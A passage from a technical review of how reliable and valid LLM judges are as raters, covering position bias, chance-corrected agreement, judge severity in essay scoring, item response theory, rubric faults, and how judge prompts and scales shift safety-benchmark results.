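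Repeatability does not rule out bias either, as section 1 showed with Qwen 3 8B. In the full results of Norman and colleagues, eight of the 17 judges tested for consistency had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot replies with expert preferences. Qwen had the highest reliability, 0.992, but a position bias of 19 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 had a reliability of 0.958 and a bias of 0.4 points, while GPT-5.4-mini had a reliability of only 0.889 but a bias of just 1.3 points. On JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers, Qwen had a test–retest reliability of 0.979 but changed its verdict on 37% of pairs when the order was reversed.

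### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.5

The same study compared 21 judges with human labels on three benchmarks, in about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench the judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible labels ("A", "B" and "tie").

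Correcting for chance explains only part of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement of 0.849 and its reported kappa of 0.51. With chance agreement (p_e) at one third, an agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably arises because the agreement percentages leave out pairs that the human raters called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to Gemini agreeing with people on about 67% of all pairs. Leaving out ties would then account for about half of the 34-point gap, and the correction for chance for the other half.

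Human raters show a similar drop. According to *MindTailor* (2026), which evaluates a system for emotional support, the original MT-Bench study found that people agreed with each other 81% of the time excluding ties and 63% including them. MindTailor's own three pairs of judges agreed on 82% to 91% of comparisons excluding ties and 66% to 76% including them. So "85% agreement" on MT-Bench is close to what people achieve, but only on the pairs where someone had a clear preference.

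On RewardBench, kappa was about 10 points below percentage agreement on average. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to the benchmark's unbalanced labels, but their shuffling had balanced them. A simpler explanation is that the judges disagreed with the labels less often. When two labels are equally common, kappa is 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the proportion of agreement, so the gap equals the rate of disagreement.

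Their advice to report kappa beside the raw percentage is still sound, and so is their warning against relying on a single benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Good agreement on one task is weak evidence that a judge can score a different behaviour with a different rubric.

### Twelve judges as essay raters

Examiners have studied human raters' severity for decades, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applies their methods to LLM judges. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. The essays were practice for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, whose rubric has five criteria worth up to 200 points each. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English essays from the ASAP collection, each already rated by two trained people. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting any data.

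On the Portuguese essays, all twelve judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Their severity varied far more, as these five show:

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

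Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation with human scores of the twelve judges, yet it scored essays 147 points below the human scores on average. Correlation stays the same when a judge subtracts a constant from every score, so it can't show how severe a judge is. The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, so they are an uncertain baseline for severity, but the 219-point range between the most lenient and the strictest judge doesn't depend on that baseline.

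The correlations also understate the judges somewhat, because the human scores contain errors too. On the English essays, the best judges correlated with one trained rater at 0.51 to 0.69, while a second trained rater correlated with that rater at 0.62 to 0.77. The difference between judges and people was much larger for severity. The two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, whereas the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. A range across eleven judges is bound to exceed a gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large.

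A researcher could report any of four figures, from 0.60 to 0.95, as the reliability of the Portuguese scores, depending on the choice of coefficient. Differences between essays and their set topics account for 60.2% of the variance, judges' severity for 16.7%, judges' reactions to particular essays or topics for 15.3%, and differences between repeated scorings for 7.8%. These shares imply an ICC of 0.60 for one judge, or 0.72 if severity is left out. The ICC for the average of all twelve judges is 0.95, and one judge's consistency with itself is about 0.91.

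If a judge is equally severe on every essay, its severity cancels out when comparing two groups it has scored, but the judges' severity was not always constant. On the Portuguese essays, judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this is an artefact, because essays that people had overrated by luck are more likely to land in the top fifth. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one rater's score and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, but they did not compress it on the third and stretched it on the fourth. Compression shrinks a real difference between groups because the judge is harsher on the better group, and stretching enlarges it.

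Updates to a judge change its severity too. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity shifted in all five:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6: 133 points stricter
- Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite: 125 points more lenient
- Llama 3.3 to Llama 4: 71 points stricter
- Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5: 45 points more lenient
- Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6: 19 points stricter

If researchers scored one group with Sonnet 4.5 and an identical group with Sonnet 4.6, the second would appear 0.74 standard deviations worse. Rescoring 20 fixed essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smallest shift needed about 100 essays. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones also changed severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations, depending on the judge. Because severity varies with the rubric, these figures for student essays don't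 carry over to transcripts of model behaviour.

Calling a judge repeatedly improved only the consistency of its scores. Nine of the twelve judges reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. Much of the variation between runs came from the temperature of 0.7 that Sunkavalli had chosen. Even the best judge matched the accuracy of a second trained rater on only one of the four English essay sets, although Sunkavalli had predicted that judges would match it. Human-scored examples helped more than repeated calls. When Sunkavalli used 100 of them to estimate and subtract each judge's average offset, the typical error on other Portuguese essays fell from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came mainly from disagreements about particular essays, which subtracting a constant cannot correct.

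Halo is the spread of one overall impression into the scores for separate criteria. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria after removing what the quality of the essay explained. In the planned comparison, halo was 0.26 for judges and 0.15 for trained people, a difference just above the margin for counting judges as worse. But the judges scored Portuguese essays and the people scored English ones. A later comparison, in which both scored the same English essays on the same traits, reversed this result. The judges' medians on two essay sets were 0.19 and 0.37, compared with 0.36 to 0.47 and 0.53 to 0.59 for the trained raters. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judges show more halo than people. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the judges' halo, from 0.31 to 0.16.

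Two other predictions failed. Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was 0.029 on the agreement scale, well within the 0.107 that chance could produce, and the test could not have detected smaller real effects. Sunkavalli also expected updates to shift severity without changing agreement with people, but agreement changed detectably in four of the five version pairs. A drop in agreement can therefore be a sign that a judge has changed, but it doesn't show whether its scores have moved up or down.

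### What item response theory adds

The audit could compare simple averages because every judge scored every essay. When judges score different responses, a strict judge and a weak set of responses look the same. Item response theory, which test designers developed to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, deals with this by giving each influence on a score its own parameter. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version called the many-facet Rasch model:

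log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is how much of the measured quality the response shows, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, α is the judge's severity, and τ_k is the height of the step from one point on the scale to the next. If one judge's α is 1 higher than another's, its odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are lower by a factor of about 2.7 for any response.

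Sachdeva and Boudol had language models rate social media comments for hate speech, using a questionnaire that more than 11,000 people had already answered. Here, a severe rater is one that is slow to call a comment hateful. Across 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with an index of general capability, so switching to a more capable judge may by itself reduce the number of comments flagged. Agreement figures also did not reveal a fault in the item about violence. Nine models agreed fairly well on it (alpha was 0.76), but the estimated steps were out of order, so the five answers did not work as five increasing levels.

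Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the model separately to human ratings and to the ratings of 17 judges on 1,600 news summaries. They then measured how far each summary's ratings were from the model's predictions. With only expert raters and the larger judges included, the two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the leftover errors correlated at only 0.09. People and judges largely agreed on which summaries were good, but found different ones hard to rate. Factual consistency with the source was relatively harder for the judges to assess, and coherence was relatively harder for people.

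In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) use a related model to separate the quality of a response from the effect of the judge's prompt. They vary the prompt with typos, line breaks or synonyms and calculate two figures. The first is how much the judge's use of the scale varies between prompts, which should be below 0.1. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of variance in the quality estimates that isn't estimation error, which should exceed 0.7. When judges rated the factual consistency of summaries, GPT-4o-mini had a variation of 0.92 and a reliability of 0.88, so its problem was sensitivity to the prompt. Gemini 2.5 had a variation of 0.07 and a reliability of 0.55, so it was stable across prompts but imprecise.

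The basic model gives each judge one severity for all responses, so if a judge is stricter only with group B, the model will underestimate the quality of group B's responses. Researchers can add a term for each combination of judge and group, as Sachdeva and Boudol did for the identity groups that the comments targeted. These terms can show that one judge treats a group differently from the other judges, but detecting a bias that all the judges share requires some scores from outside the panel.

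### Reliability of the judge or of the sample?

A reliability coefficient depends on the responses as well as the judge. Suppose a judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the responses' stable scores have a standard deviation of 1, reliability is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80. If their standard deviation is only 0.5, reliability falls to 0.50, although the judge is just as precise. A good judge can therefore get a poor coefficient on well-behaved models whose scores cluster at the floor of the scale. For the same reason, pooling two very different groups gives a higher coefficient than computing it within each group. The attenuation formula requires the within-group coefficient.

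*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates the problem with KR-20, a coefficient for yes-or-no items that measures how consistently the items separate strong responses from weak ones. Zhu constructed short answers to science questions and knew which of the ten claims on each answer's checklist it contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 of these answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the claims. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore have had almost the same KR-20, so the 0.52 can't be read as the judge's reliability.

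The near-identical values are partly a coincidence. Errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered in particular questions and answers, which raised it back up. Zhu's simulations are stronger evidence, because changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 while the error rate stayed at 4.7%. A statistic called the dependability index has a similar problem. When deciding whether an answer contained at least five of the ten claims, the judge was right 93% of the time, but the index was 0.60, and it was only 0.54 when computed from the correct verdicts.

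Zhu applies the criticism to Choi and colleagues, who conclude that a model is fundamentally unfit to judge if its marginal reliability is below 0.7. Their own results support Zhu. Seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when they rated whether chatbot replies were understandable, on a two-point scale, but between 0.79 and 0.86 when they rated the coherence of the same replies. The low values therefore seem to come from the replies or the scale, not from the judges' lack of ability.

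Zhu's experiment used one judge and artificial answers to a few questions, but the argument about what the coefficients measure doesn't depend on those details. Zhu recommends calculating any coefficient on correct labels as well as on the judge's, and reporting how often the judge errs in each direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 10.4% of missing claims as present and 0.1% of present claims as missing. If it made these errors at the same rates for two groups of models, one including 70% of the required claims and the other 40%, the true 30-point difference would appear as 27 points, a reduction that can't be calculated from KR-20.

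## Does the rubric measure the behaviour it names?

Zhu could count a judge's errors because every claim on the checklist had a known correct verdict. Nobody has a comparable answer key for sycophancy or deception, so researchers have to look for faults in the rubric's text and in how the scores vary.

### Content, convergent and discriminant validity

Content validity is how well a rubric's criteria cover all of a behaviour and nothing else. A sycophancy rubric has poor content validity if it includes flattery but omits giving in to pushback. It also does if it deducts points for warmth, a fault Pulipaka and colleagues found in some existing benchmarks. People who know the behaviour can check content validity by reading the rubric before a judge scores anything.

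Researchers need scores to check convergent and discriminant validity. Scores have convergent validity if different measures of the same behaviour agree, and discriminant validity if measures of different behaviours agree less. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 that researchers examine the two together.

Suppose a judge scores the same responses for flattery, giving in to pushback, lying and refusing harmless requests. The invented figures below show two ways those scores might correlate.

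| Correlation between | Separate behaviours | One overall impression |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and giving in | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Flattery and lying | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Flattery and refusing | −0.10 | 0.88 |
| Giving in and lying | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Giving in and refusing | −0.15 | 0.89 |
| Lying and refusing | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Judge's score and human ratings of the same behaviour | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the "separate behaviours" column, each judge score agrees more closely with human ratings of the same behaviour than with the judge's scores for other behaviours. The judge's scores for flattery and giving in correlate at 0.45, which is reasonable for two forms of sycophancy. In the other column, the judge's flattery score agrees more closely with its lying score than with human ratings of flattery. Agreement with human ratings is 0.60 in both columns, so a researcher who checked only that would miss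 the problem.

Random error lowers all these correlations. To estimate the correlation between two scores without this error, researchers divide the observed correlation by √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other). If both scores have a reliability of 0.80, an observed correlation of 0.72 becomes 0.90. Two noisy scores can therefore measure almost the same thing even if their observed correlation is moderate.

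A high correlation between the scores for two behaviours may also reflect a real link between the behaviours. A developer that trains a model carefully may reduce both its flattery and its lying, so the average scores for the two can rise and fall together across models even if the judge distinguishes them perfectly. Correlating the scores across many responses from a single model avoids this problem because the developer is the same for every response.

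*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives a real example of both patterns, apparently using SummEval's four criteria for summaries. It treats the two criteria in each pair as if they were two raters and calculates Krippendorff's alpha between them. For expert annotators, alpha was 0.52 between coherence and relevance and 0.43 between consistency and fluency, while the other four pairs were slightly negative. Crowd workers scored the four criteria almost as if they were one. On average, two LLM judges separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts, although they grouped them differently. Alpha also falls when two criteria have different average scores, so these figures may exaggerate how well the experts and judges told the criteria apart. Still, they suggest that LLM judges don't necessarily collapse the criteria into one score.

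### Halo

Scoring all criteria in one call risks a halo effect, in which the score for one criterion influences the others. Psychologists have documented this effect in human ratings since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. It can also occur with a language model judge, because each part of the model's answer depends on the text before it. If the judge first gives a low score for style, that score can affect the one it then gives for honesty.

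Scoring each criterion in a separate call hides the earlier scores from the judge, but the judge still sees the whole response and can form a general impression of it. This may be why separate calls reduced the halo effect in Sunkavalli's essay audit but did not eliminate it.

Halo can create a group difference on a criterion where the groups behave alike. Suppose two groups of models lie equally often, but one group is a point warmer, and each point of warmth raises the judge's honesty score by 0.3. Their average honesty scores will differ by 0.3 points, the same bias that gave a d of 1.7 in section 2. The same warmth could produce large differences on several other criteria, and a reader might mistake these for independent findings that support one another.

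Evidence that separate scoring changes a study's conclusions is weaker. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three LLM judges on nine sets of human-rated items, once with the whole rubric in a single call and once with one criterion per call. They treated the separate calls as their main results because of the literature on halo. Their main findings were the same either way, including the finding that, on graded scales, judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. However, the study compared LLM judges with cheaper classifiers and did not measure differences between groups of evaluated models.

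### Does the verdict follow from the criteria?

Many rubrics require a score on each criterion and then an overall verdict. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether the verdict depends on the criterion scores. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. Four judges rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better", then gave an overall verdict on the same scale in the same call.

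Feuer and colleagues call their first measure schematic adherence. They fit an equation that predicts the overall verdict o from the five criterion scores f₁ to f₅:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + error

They also fit a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines criteria in a more complicated way. R² is the share of the variance in verdicts that an equation explains, and schematic adherence is the larger of the two R² values. The table shows the share left unexplained.

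| Judge | Unexplained variance in the verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

On these figures, DeepSeek's verdicts without reasoning were only weakly related to its own scores for the five criteria. Part of the unexplained variance may be legitimate, because the prompt told judges to decide how much each criterion should count for each task. A judge that followed this instruction would use different weights for a coding question and a poem. In an equation with one set of weights for all 500 queries, that would look like a failure to follow the rubric. Differences between tasks can't easily explain the gap between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, though, since both had the same instructions.

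When Feuer and colleagues applied the same analysis to the benchmark's final rankings, the linear equation explained 99.8% of the variance. They argue that the ranking method hides the underlying disorder. The 99.8% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a ranking has one value per model and each of their model sets had only 10 to 12 models.

Their other measure, psychometric validity, combines several statistics for each criterion:

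- Cronbach's alpha is high when scores on different questions agree about which models are better. Feuer and colleagues rescale it so that 0.70 becomes 0 and 0.95 becomes 1.
- The cross-loading ratio comes from factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many scores. It compares a criterion's link to its own dimension with its strongest link to any other. A ratio of 1 becomes 0, and a ratio of 2 becomes 1.
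- The heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT) divides the typical correlation between different criteria by the typical correlation within a criterion. They rescale it as 1 − HTMT/0.85, so a ratio of 0.85 or more becomes 0.

If α′ is the rescaled alpha, D the harmonic mean of the other two rescaled values, and φ the share of judgments with no usable score, the validity of a criterion is

V = (1 − φ) × (α′ + D) / 2

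The benchmark's overall score is the average of V over the criteria. For example, a criterion with an alpha of 0.90, a cross-loading ratio of 1.2 and an HTMT of 0.60 has α′ = 0.80, D = 0.24 and V = 0.52. If a third of its scores were missing, V would fall to 0.35.

Correctness, completeness and style all had alphas of about 0.90 or more, but most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished them. Safety had a lower alpha, mainly because GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no usable safety score in 33% of cases. The judges did distinguish conciseness from the other criteria, partly because they ignored it in their verdicts.

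Halo doesn't explain all of the high correlations. One of the model sets ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a model as weak as OPT-125M is probably worse at nearly everything. V can also be misleadingly high, because a judge whose criteria were completely interchangeable would have D = 0 but could still reach V = 0.5 if its scores were consistent across questions. Anyone using the measure should therefore look at D separately.

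Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style in isolation. Absolute scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of evaluated models stayed largely the same. This suggests that most of the shift was common to all the models, although the gaps between them could have widened or narrowed without changing the ranking.

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT), a vocabulary for faults in the rubric itself, based on experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. The examples below are adapted from that paper.

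| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A term has no stated standard | Ten points for a "clear" summary |
| Ungrounded verification | A fact is checkable, but the rubric has no answer or procedure | Points for correct invoice totals, with no totals given |
| Non-atomic criterion | One item bundles several requirements | A single score for accuracy, brevity and style |
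| Missing criterion | Nothing covers a requirement of the task | An email needs a subject line, but only tone and grammar count |
| Rigid criterion | The rubric is stricter than the task | Only one code library earns points, though others work |
| Redundant criteria | Several items count the same quality | Separate points for clear writing and clear prose |
| Hackable criterion | Padding earns full marks | Points for ten advantages, relevant or not |
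| Misaligned criterion | The rubric rewards something else | Points for academic citations in a haiku |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items outweigh the main one | Five points for the filename, one for the right recommendation |

Aich and colleagues class subjective language, ungrounded verification and non-atomic criteria as threats to reliability, and the others as threats to content validity.

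To test whether statistics can detect these faults, they damaged 60 rubrics written by experts. In 75% of cases, a simple classifier using 17 measurements of each rubric correctly identified which of eight faults they had inserted. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault directly, was correct in 56.7%. The classifier had an advantage because it was given the change in each measurement from the undamaged version, which a researcher with a single rubric would not have.

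One of the measurements is the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975. If n of N experts call a criterion essential, the ratio is (n − N/2)/(N/2), so four votes out of five give 0.6 and two out of five give −0.2. Aich and colleagues compared these ratios with the weights in the original, undamaged rubrics. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where the comparison was possible, criteria rated more essential tended to carry less weight. The "experts" were five personas played by GPT-5.5, so the finding shows that one model's ratings conflict with the human authors' weights, but it doesn't establish which are right.

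Aich and colleagues didn't compare evaluated models, but the type of fault gives some indication of how it would affect a group difference. A hackable criterion favours whichever group writes longer answers, and a rigid one penalises whichever group formats its answers differently, so the error differs between groups. Vague wording may only add noise, unless the judge falls back on a preference for one group's style.

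### Does the judge follow the rubric or its own standard?

A good rubric is of little use if the judge ignores it. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges unusual definitions of safety. One definition counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted even neutral information on a sensitive subject as unsafe, so a request for self-harm support resources was unsafe.

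The new definitions should have changed more than 15% of verdicts on a set of requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the judges changed about 5%. Removing the definition made almost no difference to accuracy under the standard policy, which suggests that the judges had been applying a boundary learned in training.

The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts when Alloula and colleagues presented the same definitions as a task of sorting requests into classes 1 and 2, without mentioning safety, than when it was framed as a safety task. This suggests they were not simply failing to understand the text. Most judges could also apply an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The exceptions included the Claude models, which misjudged 15% to 45% of dangerous requests that had nothing to do with sport.

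*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) found a more favourable result using records of AI agents' actions. When a strict policy was replaced with a lenient one covering the same risks, four small judges each changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, and 397 of the 398 changes were in the right direction. Relaxing a familiar rule is probably easier for a judge than reversing what it learned about self-harm or sexual content.

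A judge can change its verdicts in the right direction but change too many or too few of them. Half of the 300 records from which this test drew its cases were ambiguous, meaning that human labels differed under strict and lenient standards. DeepSeek V3.2 changed 71% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 32%, so DeepSeek probably changed too many and Haiku too few.

Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, which three human annotators confirmed. As a baseline, they subtracted the rate at which each judge changed its verdict when nothing else had changed. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy then altered up to 9.1% of verdicts, and restructuring its sentences altered 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. For every small judge, changing the policy's meaning altered at least three times as many verdicts as any cosmetic rewrite. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger judge,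 showed no changes beyond this baseline after cosmetic rewrites, but changed 59% of its verdicts when the meaning changed. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength".

Neither study reports results separately for each evaluated model. Alloula and colleagues mainly had judges assess users' requests, and Weng and colleagues pooled the records of different agents. So their results can't show whether a judge's own standard shifts the scores of all evaluated models alike.

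Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, report results separately for two evaluated models. They took medical conversations from the benchmark HealthBench, left the models' answers unchanged, and reversed the meaning of a criterion. The judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, reversed its verdict in 32.2% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B's answers but only 16.8% for Gemma 7B's.

Bagaria and colleagues expected the verdict to reverse every time, which is too strict. If one criterion rewards advice to see a doctor and its opposite rewards advice not to, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both. Gemma's answers may have left out more of the relevant points, in which case the judge was often right to keep its verdict. The judge is also small and dates from 2024, so the low rates are a warning more about that judge than about current ones. They still show why researchers should test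 rubric changes separately for each evaluated model.

### Rewording the judge's prompt

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a shift that differs between models. Six models each answered the same 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classified each answer as harmful or not under 12 different judge prompts. The prompts shared a definition of harm but differed in whether the judge assessed each claim separately and whether it had an expert persona. Zhang wrote three wordings of each combination.

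| Evaluated model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Changing the judge's prompt moved DeepSeek's rate by 24.2 points and GPT-4.1's by about 2, even though the responses being judged stayed the same. Most of this came from wording alone, since prompts with the same structure and persona still produced rates up to 20.1 points apart. The gap between DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 was 10 points under one prompt and 32 under another.

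The group comparison from section 1 is just as sensitive to the choice of prompt. If we count GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet as closed models and the other four as open-weight, the open-weight group has a higher average harmful rate under all 12 prompts. But the gap ranges from 1.8 to 7.3 points, so one study could report a gap about four times as large as another's only because it used a different prompt.

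Kimi and GPT-4.1 had similar harmful rates under one judge prompt (3.9% and 3.2%), but under another Kimi's rose to 17.5% and GPT-4.1's only to 5.2%, so low starting rates don't fully explain why some models hardly moved. The type of request is a likelier explanation. Harmful rates for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. The prompts all defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, and that definition is hard to apply to a reply that paraphrases a protected text. If a model writes many such borderline replies, its score will depend heavily on how the judge reads the prompt, unlike the score of a model that refuses outright.

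The prompt also changed some rankings. Claude Sonnet had a lower harmful rate than GLM-5 under some prompts and a higher one under others, and when Zhang resampled the requests, the order of these two models depended on the prompt in 84% of samples. DeepSeek was consistently the least safe. Rankings agreed well overall, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.89, where 1 means identical order. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate. It also used only one answer from each model to each request.

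### Changing the scale

Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the scale as well as the prompt. They had 10 judges rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity. Each judge used three levels of prompt detail and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), which gave 120 combinations of judge, prompt and scale for each task. They converted every score to the 1–7 scale and compared it with the average rating from 10 or 15 people.

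The average error reported in section 1 was small, but changing only the scale could shift a judge's bias by up to 0.93 points. Nearly all of this effect came from toxicity ratings on the scale from −3 to 3, which were 0.31 points too high on average. Among the other scales, the choice of scale changed toxicity bias by only 0.07 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that judges read zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic.

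This mistake would affect some groups more than others. A harmless sentence should get −3, which converts to 1, but a judge that gives it zero raises its converted score to 4. If the judge did this with one harmless sentence in ten, the average for harmless sentences would rise by 0.3 points, while the scores of very toxic sentences would stay the same. The error would therefore raise the average of a well-behaved group of models more than that of a badly behaved one, shrinking the difference between them. The experiment can't test this directly, because one model, Grok 4.1, wrote all the sentences.

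In a separate task, the judges marked 600 answers as correct or incorrect against a key. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, and prompt detail had little effect on their accuracy. But with the shortest prompt, 81% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct, compared with 52% with the longest. Because weaker groups give more wrong answers, these errors raise their scores more and make the gap between groups look smaller. All 600 answers came from a single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the size of that effect is unknown.

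### Clearer wording, same distance from people

One possible remedy is to clarify the parts of a rubric on which judges disagree. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges from three companies. They split each rubric into clauses and measured how often the judges disagreed on each one. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the most disputed clauses, using examples of the disagreements but no human labels. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way.

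On SummEval, clarifying the disputed clauses raised Krippendorff's alpha among the judges by 0.069 (95% CI 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting other clauses had almost no effect, so the choice of clauses mattered. Agreement with the expert ratings did not improve; Kendall's τ changed by −0.007 (CI −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and on USR, a set of rated dialogue replies, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

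The judges converged on a shared interpretation of the SummEval rubric, but it was no closer to the experts' interpretation. One reason may be that the experts had worked from the original guidelines. When an editor model resolves an ambiguity without information about how the experts resolved it, the new wording may define a slightly different quality from the one the experts rated. Clarifications based on human decisions might work better.

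Han and Kim report how closely the judges agreed but not the average score for each evaluated model, so their results don't show whether the clarified rubric changed all models' scores equally. If the editor's reading of the rubric favoured one group's style, the new wording would enlarge the difference between groups, and the judges would agree more closely on that larger difference.

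## How much does a difference between models depend on the judge?

Suppose two judges apply the same rubric to the same responses from two models, A and B. The first judge gives A an average of 4.0 and B an average of 3.5. The second gives them 3.6 and 3.4. The second judge is stricter with both models, but by 0.4 points for A and only 0.1 for B, so the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. If the second judge had been equally stricter with both, the gap would have stayed the same. The change in the gap comes from the *model-by-judge interaction*, the part of a score that depends on the particular combination of model and judge. A study with one judge can't detect this interaction because it has no other judge's scores to compare.

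### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory (Cronbach et al., 1972) is a method for estimating how much each source contributes to the variance in scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply it to LLM judges. Researchers first decide what the scores should tell apart, here the evaluated models. They then list the conditions that could equally well have been different, such as the items, judges and repeated runs. In a "G-study", every judge scores every model on every item, so researchers can estimate the variance from each source. A "D-study" uses those estimates to predict how reliable the average scores would be with more or fewer items, judges or runs.

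A single score is the sum of these parts:

score = overall mean + model + item + judge + (model × item) + (model × judge) + (item × judge) + (model × item × judge) + run-to-run error

If the same judges score all the models on the same items, the item, judge and item × judge parts affect every model alike and cancel in a comparison. The other parts don't. Write σ²_s for the variance between models (s for "system", the usual word in these papers), σ²_si for the model-by-item interaction, σ²_sj for the model-by-judge interaction, σ²_sij for the three-way interaction and σ²_e for run-to-run error. With n_i items, n_j judges and n_r runs, the error variance in a model's average is

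σ²_δ = σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sij/(n_i n_j) + σ²_e/(n_i n_j n_r)

and the reliability of the averages is

Eρ² = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_δ)

A large judge effect does not always threaten a comparison between models, because some parts of it cancel. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges assess four models' answers to 36 prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the benchmark's average score, and judges' disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The 43.8% reflects how severe the judges are overall. Severity matters for a claim that 94% of responses are safe, but it cancels when the models are compared with one another. Messing didn't estimate the model-by-judge interaction separately.

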